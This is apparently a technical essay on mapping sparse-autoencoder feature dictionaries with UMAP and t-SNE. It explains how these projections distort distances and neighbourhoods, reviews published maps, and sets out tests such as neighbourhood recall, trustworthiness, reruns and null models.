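For each feature i, UMAP finds the k nearest features under a distance d that the user chooses. Let ρᵢ be the distance to the nearest of them (ignoring exact duplicates). The link from i to j gets the weight

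w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour has weight 1 because its distance minus ρᵢ is zero. The algorithm searches for the σᵢ that makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. McInnes and colleagues chose this target because it worked well in experiments.

Suppose the distance is 1 minus the cosine and k = 4, so the weights must add up to 2. The first feature below has close neighbours, while the second has neighbours no closer than those of a random direction in Gemma 2 2B.

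| | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines of a feature with close neighbours | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cosines of an isolated feature | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.065 | 0.06 |
| Weights, the same for both features | 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

For the first feature, σ is about 0.26. For the second, the gaps between distances are 20 times smaller, so σ is also 20 times smaller and both features get identical weights. UMAP is designed to even out differences in density this way, but as a result, a link of weight 1 can connect a feature to a near-duplicate or to a chance neighbour.

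The link from i to j often has a different weight from the link from j to i, and one of the links may not exist. If the two weights are a and b, UMAP merges them into a + b − ab. This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, if their probabilities are a and b. Weights of 0.47 and 0.32 give 0.64, while 0.47 and a missing link give 0.47. If either weight is 1, the merged weight is 1, so every feature keeps at least one link of weight 1.

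In the second stage, UMAP gives each pair of positions a similarity v between 0 and 1:

v(i, j) = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

Here a and b are constants that depend on one of the settings (and have nothing to do with the two link weights). If both equal 1, this is the same heavy-tailed curve as in t-SNE, before the division by the sum over all pairs. The loss is a cross-entropy between the merged weights w and the similarities v:

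loss = Σᵢⱼ [ w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v)) ]

The first term pulls linked features together, and the second pushes apart features with weak or missing links. Calculating the second term for all 134 million pairs of features in the dictionary at every step would be slow, so UMAP samples pairs instead. On each pass, it selects each link with a probability equal to its weight and moves one of the linked features towards the other. It then pushes that feature away from a few others chosen at random. UMAP computes the starting layout from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network's links, which gives more consistent results than a random start.

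With k = 15, UMAP links each feature to its 15 nearest neighbours out of 16,383 candidates and discards the other distances. Two features have no link if neither is among the other's 15 nearest, whether their cosine similarity is 0.05 or −0.5. Their distance on the page then depends on the rest of the network and on the random pushes.

### What the UMAP settings change

The n_neighbors setting is the number k. A small value preserves fine detail and tends to break the map into many separate pieces. A large value shows the broad layout but averages away groups much smaller than k. McInnes and colleagues tried various values on points scattered at random through a cube, which have no real clusters, and low values still produced apparent structure from sampling noise. The same could happen with dictionaries, where many features may have only chance neighbours.

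UMAP's min_dist setting controls how tightly points can pack on the page. UMAP uses it to fit the constants a and b, so that points closer than min_dist count as fully similar. The setting affects the second stage but not the network, and McInnes and colleagues call it an essentially aesthetic parameter. The same cluster may therefore look compact at a low min_dist and loose at a higher one.

The metric is the distance d. For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank neighbours in the same order, though the weights differ slightly. Encoder directions usually differ in length, so the Euclidean distance between them partly reflects length, while cosine distance ignores it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* warns that a few very long vectors can obscure the structure among the rest in PCA and in UMAP with Euclidean distance. McInnes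 and colleagues used cosine distance for a dataset of three million word and phrase vectors, the closest in their tests to a dictionary of features, and Euclidean distance for all their other datasets.

The search for neighbours works with any valid measure of dissimilarity, so the input doesn't have to be a set of directions. A researcher could use 1 minus the phi coefficient to get a map that places features near each other if they tend to fire together. A map of decoder directions would put the two "Monday" features from the previous section on top of each other, but there would be no reason for them to be neighbours on this map, because they never fire together.

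UMAP is popular for large dictionaries partly because it is fast. In tests by McInnes and colleagues on 200,000 word vectors with 300 dimensions, UMAP took 361 seconds. A widely used version of t-SNE took 16,906 seconds (nearly five hours), but a faster version took 652, so the gap depends a good deal on the software.

UMAP maps also vary from run to run because the neighbour search is approximate and the pushes are random. To measure stability, McInnes and colleagues mapped samples from a dataset of a million cells, then shifted, rotated and rescaled each map to fit the map of the full dataset. With 5% of the cells, UMAP's map matched its full map better than t-SNE's did at any sample size. But the cell data had 17 dimensions, so the result may not hold for dictionaries with thousands of dimensions.

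### Published maps of dictionaries

Anthropic's work made maps of SAE features familiar. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and published the features for readers to browse, along with a two-dimensional map. Anthropic described the work as decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), included feature maps for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. A dictionary that size is too large to take in at once, even as a map, so readers have to zoom in on the neighbourhood of one feature.

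In 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, an interactive UMAP map of SAE features from an intermediate layer of Meta's open model. The map was meant to help users find features for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. It has clusters for biomedical knowledge, programming and physics, and a large, detailed one for sounds and characters. The map reflects the internet chat data that Goodfire used as the SAE's only training text, and it omits about 3.5% of the features, which Goodfire removed because they were harmful or dead. Goodfire has since deprecated the interface and the accompanying programming tools.

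Many features for formatting tokens and repeated text, such as the statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date, lie in small islands away from the main body of the map. Goodfire offers two possible explanations. Special tokens often produce very long activation vectors, so their features might be long too, and therefore far from the others. Alternatively, the SAE and the model may have memorised text that occurs in every chat, which would affect how they represent it.

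The first explanation works only if the features had different lengths and the metric was sensitive to them. Goodfire's post gives neither the metric nor the vectors, so readers can't check either condition. A third possibility follows from how UMAP works. If the nearest neighbours of a group's members all lie inside the group, and no outside feature has a group member among its nearest neighbours, then the group has no links to the rest of the network. UMAP then applies only repulsion between the two, which pushes the group away even if it was not especially distant in the full space. Formatting features plausibly form such a group, since they resemble one another more than they resemble anything else. The islands may well be real neighbourhoods, but the size of the gaps around them means little.

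Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used UMAP to compare two versions of ALBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to detect suicidal thinking in Reddit posts. They trained one version on real posts and the other on a dataset that added synthetic posts on under-represented topics. For each version, they trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream of the final layer, scaled the decoder directions to length 1, and ran UMAP on them. They coloured each feature by the topic whose posts activated it most strongly on average.

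The features for immigration, perfectionism and family issues were few and scattered on the first model's map, but more numerous and compactly grouped on the second model's map. Ghanadian and colleagues call UMAP's role in their method "primarily exploratory and qualitative" and acknowledge that its settings can influence the clusters. As a quantitative measure, they used the cosine distance between the average feature activations for posts on a topic and the average for unrelated Reddit posts. This distance was larger in the second model for 11 of 13 topics. It rose from 0.178 to 0.513 for relationship problems and from 0.015 to 0.199 for immigration, but fell slightly for hopelessness and unemployment.

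It is sensible to form a hypothesis from the plot and test it with a number, but this number measures how differently the features respond to two kinds of text. The plot instead seemed to show that the decoder directions for one topic lie close together, which the average cosine between those directions would have tested directly. The posts on each topic in the test set were also synthetic, which may have favoured the model trained on synthetic posts. The paper's conclusion still lists the compact clusters on the UMAP plots as its first finding.

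### One dictionary, two maps

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly that the choice of vectors matters. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts, to reduce the compute needed for training. For each activation, a small routing network scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring expert encodes and reconstructs the activation. An expert's encoder directions therefore operate only on the activations routed to it.

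Mudide and colleagues took a Switch SAE with about 65,000 features and eight experts, and ran t-SNE once on its encoder directions and once on its decoder directions. In the encoder plot, features from the same expert clustered together. Around the edge of the plot were isolated points, which turned out on closer inspection to be tight groups of features from different experts. In other words, several experts had learned the same feature. The decoder plot was more diffuse, with no comparably clear clusters. (Some of the isolated points on Goodfire's map could be stacks of near-duplicates too, although that map came from UMAP and, as far as is known, from an ordinary SAE.)

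Measurements in the full space support the idea that experts share many decoder directions. In Switch SAEs with 24,576 features, trained on GPT-2 small, about 5 to 10% of decoder directions had a cosine above 0.9 with another decoder direction, while none did in ordinary TopK SAEs of the same size. For a version with 16 experts, Mudide and colleagues also matched each decoder direction in one expert to the closest one in another expert and averaged the cosines. Every pair of experts had a higher average than two random blocks of a TopK dictionary, which averaged about 0.2. Some pairs were much more alike than others, so the experts specialised to a degree.

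The encoder clusters must have developed during training, because every encoder direction in a Switch SAE starts out parallel to its decoder direction. Mudide and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a possible reason is that the two vectors have different functions. A decoder direction has to represent what a concept adds to the activation, which is much the same whichever expert handles the concept. An encoder direction only has to detect the concept among the activations its expert receives. Because the router chose those activations for that expert, they have something in common, and all the expert's encoder directions can adapt to it in the same way.

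A reader could conclude from the encoder plot alone that the experts divide the concepts between them, or from the decoder plot alone that the division hardly matters. Both plots are single t-SNE runs, and Mudide and colleagues don't report the perplexity or other settings. Counting how many of a feature's nearest neighbours belong to its own expert would measure the contrast without any projection. The share among, say, the 20 nearest encoder directions could be compared with the share among the 20 nearest decoder directions. With eight equal experts, chance alone would give a share of about one in eight.

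## Why two-dimensional plots distort distances and neighbourhoods

No choice of settings can make a two-dimensional plot of a dictionary show all its distances accurately. A dictionary holds thousands of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and therefore nearly equidistant, but a plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The most even arrangement of four points is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides.

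### Thousands of nearly equal distances

In a structureless dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the cosines of all pairs lie between about −0.12 and 0.12. If the vectors have length 1, the distances between them lie between 1.33 and 1.50, so the longest is only 1.13 times the shortest.

When 16,384 points are plotted on a page, the longest distance between any two must be at least 127 times the shortest. Let d be the shortest distance and D the longest, and draw a circle of diameter d around every point. The circles don't overlap, and together they fit inside a region at most D + d across. The area of that region can't exceed the area of a circle of diameter D + d, so 16,384 d² ≤ (D + d)², and D/d is at least √16384 − 1 = 127. This bound holds for every projection method. Real dictionaries have some pairs of features that are much closer together, but most of their features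 are still nearly perpendicular.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured this effect in data on gene activity in individual cells, which researchers often visualise with t-SNE and UMAP. Among groups of equidistant cells and groups of close neighbours, the ratio of longest to shortest distance was 4 to 200 times larger in the two-dimensional plots than in the original data. They also state that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches a standard formula for how many dimensions are always enough, so some datasets may need fewer, though equidistant points need more than two.

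### Near-duplicates and near-strangers

UMAP and t-SNE sidestep part of this problem by concentrating on each feature's nearest neighbours, but they discard how near those neighbours are. Even a much larger contrast than in the earlier UMAP example, again with four neighbours and cosine distance, leaves no trace in the link weights:

| | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances from feature A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
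| Distances from feature B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Either row minus its smallest distance (ρ) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Link weights for both features | 1 | 0.615 | 0.297 | 0.088 |

Feature A's nearest neighbour is probably a near-duplicate, while feature B's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than expected by chance, and B's fourth-nearest neighbour is perpendicular to it. UMAP and t-SNE both treat A's near-duplicates and B's barely related neighbours alike.

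In mouse embryo data, Chari and Pachter picked out more than 2.5 million small groups of cells that were equidistant from one another. The distances were short in some groups and long in others, but both kinds of group were equally scattered on the UMAP plot.

UMAP also loses most of the information in the weights. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of the random pushes that UMAP uses to separate points. In the published loss function, two unlinked points repel each other with a weight of 1. In the software, the effective weight is

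(dᵢ + dⱼ) m / 2n

where dᵢ is the total weight of point i's links, m is the number of pushes for each pull, and n is the number of points. For 16,384 features with 15 neighbours each and the default of five pushes, this is about 0.001.

With so little repulsion, every link pulls its two features almost completely together. For a pair considered alone, the loss is lowest when their similarity on the page is w / (w + 0.001), where w is the weight of their link. That gives 0.999 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 0.088. In effect, UMAP reproduces which features are linked but shows little of how strongly. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on data from worm cells. They inverted the weights, so that the weakest links became the strongest, and got a qualitatively similar map.

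The strong pull also makes shapes too thin. When Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, it squeezed the ring almost to a line, even though the data were already two-dimensional and the layout started from the correct positions. A thin line of features on a UMAP plot may therefore be a broad band in the full space.

### What a cluster on the page means

t-SNE does find clusters that are clear enough. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it recovers well-separated ones. But a reader of a map has to reason in the other direction, from clusters on the page to clusters in the data, and that inference is much weaker.

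Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measured cluster strength with the silhouette score. For each point, the score compares the average distance to its own group, a, with the average distance to the nearest other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score of 0 means they aren't separated. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset there is another with an arbitrarily weaker score but exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. This is because t-SNE's output doesn't change when you multiply all squared distances by a constant or add a constant to them.

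For example, two groups of features might have a cosine of 0.75 between members of the same group and 0 between members of different groups. The squared distances are then 0.5 within groups and 2 between them, and the silhouette score is 0.5. If the cosine within each group drops to 0.015, the squared distances become 1.97 and 2, and the score falls below 0.01. The new squared distances are the old ones multiplied by 0.02 plus 1.96, so the two cases can't be told apart from their t-SNE plots.

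The theorem allows n − 1 dimensions for n points. In a dictionary with only 2,304 dimensions, the random scatter of about 0.02 in the cosines would hide a difference of 0.015 but not one of 0.15, so groups with an internal cosine of 0.15 could well look about as distinct as groups with one of 0.75. Bergam and colleagues also built a copy of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with less distinct clusters, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The copy kept every cell's neighbours in the same order, so its plot misrepresented only how distinct the clusters were.

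This insensitivity can also be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE is unaffected by a uniform increase. When Bergam and colleagues raised the dimension of a two-group dataset from 250 to 4,000, the distances became nearly equal, but the plot still showed the two groups. A t-SNE plot can therefore reveal a weak grouping that raw distances obscure, though the gap between the groups in the plot does not measure how strong the grouping is.

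Nearly equidistant data can also produce clusters that mean nothing. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE plots, and UMAP was also unstable on the same data. They chose the changes for their effect, so ordinary noise may not be as harmful. But the squared distances in a structureless dictionary already vary by about 2%, which could easily produce accidental patterns like those in UMAP plots of random points in a cube.

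The size of a cluster in the plot is also a poor guide to how spread out its features are in the original space. Because t-SNE and UMAP adjust the scale around each feature, a tight group and a loose group with the same number of features can cover similar areas. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and user studies and concludes that the two methods are suitable for identifying neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances between points or clusters, the separation of labelled classes, or cluster density.

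Jeon and colleagues examined 136 visual analytics papers. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, often for tasks they don't suit, and more than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues counted poor choices of method, which don't always lead to false conclusions. For tasks that involve distance or density, they prefer PCA or multidimensional scaling, which positions points to match the original distances as well as possible. Neither helps much with a whole dictionary, because two principal components capture so little of the variance and no two-dimensional layout can reproduce thousands of equal distances.

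Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suited to finding outliers. Jeon and colleagues list this as a strength of t-SNE and UMAP, partly because people in a user study found outliers best with those methods. Bergam and colleagues consider t-SNE the wrong tool for it. They proved that in a finished t-SNE plot of many points, no single point can be farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the separation seldom exceeded 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. So t-SNE may show that a point doesn't belong to a cluster but hide how far away it is. Decoder directions of length 1 can't be extreme outliers, since no two are more than 2 apart, but encoder directions can be if their lengths vary widely.

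The gaps between clusters depend heavily on where the points start. In UMAP, the starting layout and the random pushes mostly determine the relative positions of unlinked groups. Damrich and Hamprecht cite Kobak and Linderman's finding that t-SNE captures more of the large-scale arrangement when it starts from a layout as informative as UMAP's. An arrangement may therefore recur with every random seed only because every run began from the same layout.

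### Missing and false neighbours

A map can be useful without accurate distances if it keeps neighbours together, but having only two dimensions limits that too. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat the data as a network with links between neighbours. A map must place linked points less than r apart and unlinked points at least αr apart, where an α below 1 lets the two ranges of distance overlap. They proved that for almost all networks of n points, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to log n, whatever the method. The requirement is only slightly weaker for networks in which every point has the same small number of links.

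The growth is slow, however, and the constants in the proof are loose. For 16,384 points with 15 links each and α = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of less than two dimensions. The theorem rules out a method that works for datasets of every size, but it doesn't prove that a dictionary of this size has no faithful two-dimensional map.

In two dimensions, a feature can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. If features P and Q both have feature H as their nearest neighbour, then PQ is at least as long as the other two sides of the triangle PQH, so the angle at H is at least 60 degrees. Six such angles fill the 360 degrees around H. In thousands of dimensions, one feature can be the nearest neighbour of thousands. Features like this are called hubs, and any flat map of them must misplace most of the features around them.

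Hubs can also obscure the structure of the other points in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. When the researchers added a single point at the average of all the others, it became the nearest neighbour of most points, and the plot no longer showed two separate groups. Adding 220 such points to a collection of 2,225 news articles halved the plot's silhouette score. One added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

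No feature in a dictionary of unit vectors can sit at the average, but a feature that points in a direction many others partly share could have a similar effect. A cosine of 0.15 with most of the dictionary would be enough, because a typical chance neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.08. Some of the features mentioned earlier were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that production SAEs may contain such hubs.

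Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in a two-dimensional map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard similarity was below 0.3. Two sets of 30 have a similarity of about 0.3 when they share 14 members. Because both sets are the same size, a false neighbour replaces each missing one. Chari and Pachter then fitted the same cells to the outline of an elephant, and this map preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within them, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such two-dimensional maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

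In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but argued that it tested the wrong properties. They looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the page:

| Map | Share of the ten true neighbours kept | Accuracy of predicting cell type from neighbours on the page |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | 15 to 40% | Above 90% |
| PCA and the elephant | Below 5% | Below 62% |

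Most of the false neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps were therefore of the same type as the cell they were placed near. The type labels came from clustering the original data, which could have favoured these methods, but simulated cells with known types led to the same conclusion.

If dictionaries behave similarly, the general topic of a region on the map is more reliable than which dots are closest to a feature. The 90% figure probably doesn't carry over, since few groups of features are as distinct as cell types. Lause and colleagues agree with their opponents that maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for further calculations. They still recommend using maps to form hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses in the full space.

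The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) takes the same position. Its 21 authors include Kobak and McInnes, one of UMAP's creators. They point out that clustering draws less criticism, although it forces every item into a discrete group and may distort the data more. They also concede that a misleading picture is hard to disregard once seen. The defenders have the better case when the plot is used to browse a dictionary by topic, but a claim about the dictionary's geometry needs evidence from the full space.

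In plots of large dictionaries, dots also cover one another. If a million features are each drawn as a dot three pixels wide and three high on a plot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, an average pixel lies under nine dots, and a pixel in a dense cluster lies under many more. At each pixel, the reader sees only the colour of the last dot drawn, so a cluster that looks uniform may contain features from several topics. Zooming in reduces the overlap but doesn't correct the positions of misplaced dots.

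### Maps of different layers

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to map features from each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They started with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features per layer and kept the features whose explanations matched a list of everyday concepts, such as foods and animals. The maps were densely clustered in early layers, split into two large clusters in the middle layers, and merged again in later layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model moves from general representations to specialised concepts and then combines them.

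There is little evidence for this account. The same paper draws the features as a network of overlapping neighbourhoods, which in the middle layers shows many small clusters where UMAP shows two large ones. Each layer's map also contains a different set of features, chosen by their explanations, so a change in the selection could alter the map even if the geometry stayed the same.

Separately fitted maps have no common coordinates. Rotating or reflecting a map leaves its loss unchanged, so it means nothing that a feature sits at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the next. Rotating the second map to fit the first doesn't repair neighbourhoods that the two runs split in different places. Bergam and colleagues proved that two datasets with almost identical distances can produce any two plots that t-SNE is able to produce, so maps can differ dramatically even when the dictionaries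 barely differ. Aligned UMAP fits several maps together, but it requires a list of which points correspond. Separate dictionaries don't come with such a list, and matching their features is a separate problem.

Putting all layers on one map gives them common coordinates, but the layers may separate for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose every decoder direction at layer 5 has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction a, every one at layer 20 has a cosine of 0.3 with a perpendicular direction b, and the rest of each vector is random. Two features from the same layer then have an average cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while two from different layers average 0. With 16,384 features per layer, a feature's 15 nearest neighbours in its own layer have cosines above about 0.15, while chance neighbours in the other layer reach only about 0.08. UMAP would link each feature almost entirely to its own layer and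 draw two separate clusters. It would link a layer-5 feature to its counterpart at layer 20 only if their cosine exceeded about 0.15.

Subtracting each layer's average direction removes such an offset, but it also removes any real difference that all the layer's features share.

Differences in vector length can also produce misleading neighbours. Suppose all the feature vectors are perpendicular to each other, with length 1 at layer 5 and length 3 at layer 20. The Euclidean distance is 1.4 between two layer-5 features, 3.2 between features from different layers, and 4.2 between two layer-20 features. Every layer-20 feature is then closer to all the layer-5 features than to any other feature in its own layer, even though its direction is no more similar to theirs. Using cosine distance or scaling every vector to length 1 avoids this error.

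Biologists face the same difficulty when they merge cells from two experiments. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells using two methods. Both methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the full space, but on the UMAP maps the sets looked well mixed with one method and separate with the other. Adding new points to an existing map is also risky. When Chari and Pachter placed evenly spread random points on a UMAP map fitted to real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

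## Testing a plot and replacing it with a graph

Anyone with a dictionary's vectors can measure how far a plot departs from them. This score shows whether the plot is faithful to the vectors, but not whether the vectors have any structure beyond chance. Testing for structure requires a null model, which is a comparison set that lacks the structure in question and is plotted with the same method and settings. Some researchers skip the projection and instead build a graph that links features that are close in the full space or fire together.

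### True and false neighbours

Let A(i) be the k features nearest to feature i in the full space, and B(i) the k features nearest to it on the page. Neighbourhood recall is the share of the true neighbours that the plot keeps:

recall(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

If 3 of a feature's 10 true neighbours remain among its 10 nearest on the page, recall is 0.3. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a random arrangement would give an average recall of 10/16,383, or about 0.0006. A recall of 0.3 is therefore about 500 times better than chance, even though 7 of the 10 nearest dots are false neighbours.

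Recall makes no distinction between a false neighbour that only just missed the true list and one that has nothing to do with the feature. Trustworthiness does. Let r(i, j) be feature j's place in the list of i's neighbours in the full space, where the nearest has rank 1. For n features,

trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

where j runs over the false neighbours, those in B(i) but not in A(i). The factor before the sums puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuity, which *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) defines alongside it, swaps the two spaces. It sums over the true neighbours that are missing from B(i) and uses their ranks on the page. Low continuity means that the plot has torn neighbours apart, and low trustworthiness means that it has put unrelated features together. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*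 (2023) considers trustworthiness at small k especially important for interpreting a plot.

Both scores also exist for single points. *Channel Charting* (2018), a paper on locating mobile users from radio signals, computes trustworthiness for each point and then averages. With k = 10 and 16,384 features, one feature could score as follows:

| The ten nearest features on the page | Recall | Trustworthiness |
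|---|---|---|
| 3 true neighbours, 7 with true ranks around 100 | 0.3 | 0.996 |
| 3 true neighbours, 7 random features | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 10 random features | about 0 | 0.50 |

In the top row, seven of the ten neighbours in the plot are false, but they come from the nearest 1% of the dictionary, so trustworthiness is almost perfect. A feature could score 0.9 with ten false neighbours whose average rank is about 1,650. For a large dictionary, trustworthiness is informative only alongside recall.

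To test distances as well as neighbours, researchers can use a rank correlation. They rank all m pairs of features by distance in the full space, and again by distance on the page. If g is the difference between a pair's two ranks, and there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ g² / (m(m² − 1))

At most 0.12% of the dictionary's 134 million pairs consist of a feature and one of its ten nearest neighbours, so the correlation is barely affected by whether the plot preserves neighbourhoods. It mostly reflects the order of distances between nearly perpendicular features, and much of that order is noise. The correlation is more useful for a small group of features, or for the distances between cluster centres.

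None of these scores detects a loss of density, because they all rely on ranks or lists. *FADEx* (2026) detects it with a ratio, the average distance on the page from a point to its true neighbours divided by the same average in the full space. In the previous section, feature A's four neighbours were 0.14 away on average and feature B's were 0.94 away. If a map draws the two neighbourhoods at the same size, A's ratio is 6.6 times B's, even if recall and trustworthiness are perfect for both. Units on the page are arbitrary, so the ratio can be compared only between features on the same map.

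### Which dots to distrust

An average score doesn't show where a plot goes wrong. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, developed two scores for individual points in t-SNE and UMAP plots. Their method changes one point's original vector, holds all the other dots in place, and finds the best new position for its dot. This takes far less computation than rerunning the whole projection.

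The perturbation score is the distance the dot moves after a moderate change. A point between two overlapping clusters may jump from one to the other, so high scores mark places where the plot shows a sharper boundary than the data contain. The singularity score measures sensitivity to a tiny change, and high scores appear where a continuous group has been split into fragments in the plot. When Liu and colleagues mapped photographs by their representations in an image classifier, t-SNE placed ambiguous images in clearly separate clusters, and those images tended to have high perturbation scores. Singularity scores rose at low perplexity. They recommend using a perplexity no lower than the point at which these scores stop falling steeply as perplexity increases.

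The shortcut assumes that changing one point barely moves the others. In four datasets, deleting a point shifted the layout by 4 to 7% of its overall size when there were 1,000 points and by 3 to 4% when there were 5,000. Hubs could break the assumption, since adding a single point hid two groups in the t-SNE experiment described earlier. Before using these scores on a dictionary, a researcher could delete a few features with many close neighbours, rerun the projection, and see how much the layout changes.

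### Rerunning the projection

A simpler check is to repeat the projection with other random seeds. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. They aligned each map with the first and measured how much the two differed. Stability varied widely. On a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run.

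UMAP's maps of points from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, were almost identical across random seeds. The same dense and sparse patches appeared each time because UMAP was accurately reproducing chance variations in that one sample, so a pattern can persist across a thousand seeds and still be noise.

Nylund and colleagues therefore also change the data, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and take each dot's median position across the aligned maps. Noise of 1 or 5% reduced the false patches with little effect on quality scores. More noise generally improved the broad layout but damaged local neighbourhoods.

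Adding a little noise to a dictionary's directions is a good way to test whether neighbours are close only by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, adding 5% noise to two random directions changes their cosine by about 0.0015. In a dictionary with no structure, the cosines of neighbours ranked around fifteenth differ by only about 0.0004 from one to the next, so the noise changes some of the links that UMAP uses. It would not displace a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3. Clusters of real neighbours should therefore survive the noise, as well as a change in UMAP's number of neighbours from, say, 15 to 30.

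Retraining the SAE is a much harsher test of a plot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, identical except for their random seed, shared only 30% of their features. Any map therefore shows the result of one training run.

### Null models made of random directions

The easiest null model is a set of random directions with the same number of vectors and dimensions as the dictionary. If a UMAP plot of them shows similar clumps, the clumps in the real plot are not evidence of structure. But the vectors in real dictionaries are closer together than random directions, possibly only because they spread further along some axes than others. A stricter null model draws vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the dictionary and scales them to length 1. This keeps roughly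 the same overall shape without building in any clusters or near-duplicates.

The controls need the same treatment as the real vectors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares 40 released SAE decoders with random controls of the same shape, and argues that only the difference from the control is informative about the dictionary. It first scales every vector to length 1, because changing the lengths alone could shift its measurements by more than any dictionary differed from its control. It also points out that dead features still have directions and alter the measured geometry of the others, although they don't affect what the model computes. A map of decoder directions has the same problem, since dead features can appear as neighbours of live ones.

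For a claim about a chosen group, such as "food features lie close together", the best control is other features from the same dictionary. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses this kind of control when testing whether SAE features can suppress personal information in a model's output. Random directions in the full space would be almost perpendicular to the region where activations lie, and might disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. The paper therefore adds a control that replaces each chosen feature's direction with those of 20 other live features from the same SAE. For a plot, one would compare the food features with many random groups of the same number of features from the dictionary.

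### SAEs with nothing to find

A random network provides a different kind of null model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then tested how well the explanations predicted where the features fired. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was clearer in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores did separate trained and random networks in a one-layer model.

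The features differed more than their scores did. Features from random networks fired mostly on one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This fits with *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which found only slight similarity between SAE features from a trained Pythia 70M and those from a randomised copy.

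Clusters of features for particular words or punctuation marks on a map are therefore weak evidence of anything the network learned. One of Heap and colleagues' random variants kept the trained word embeddings, so some similarity between related words could pass through it and appear on a map. A cluster of abstract features in a late layer would be much stronger evidence if it disappeared in the random network.

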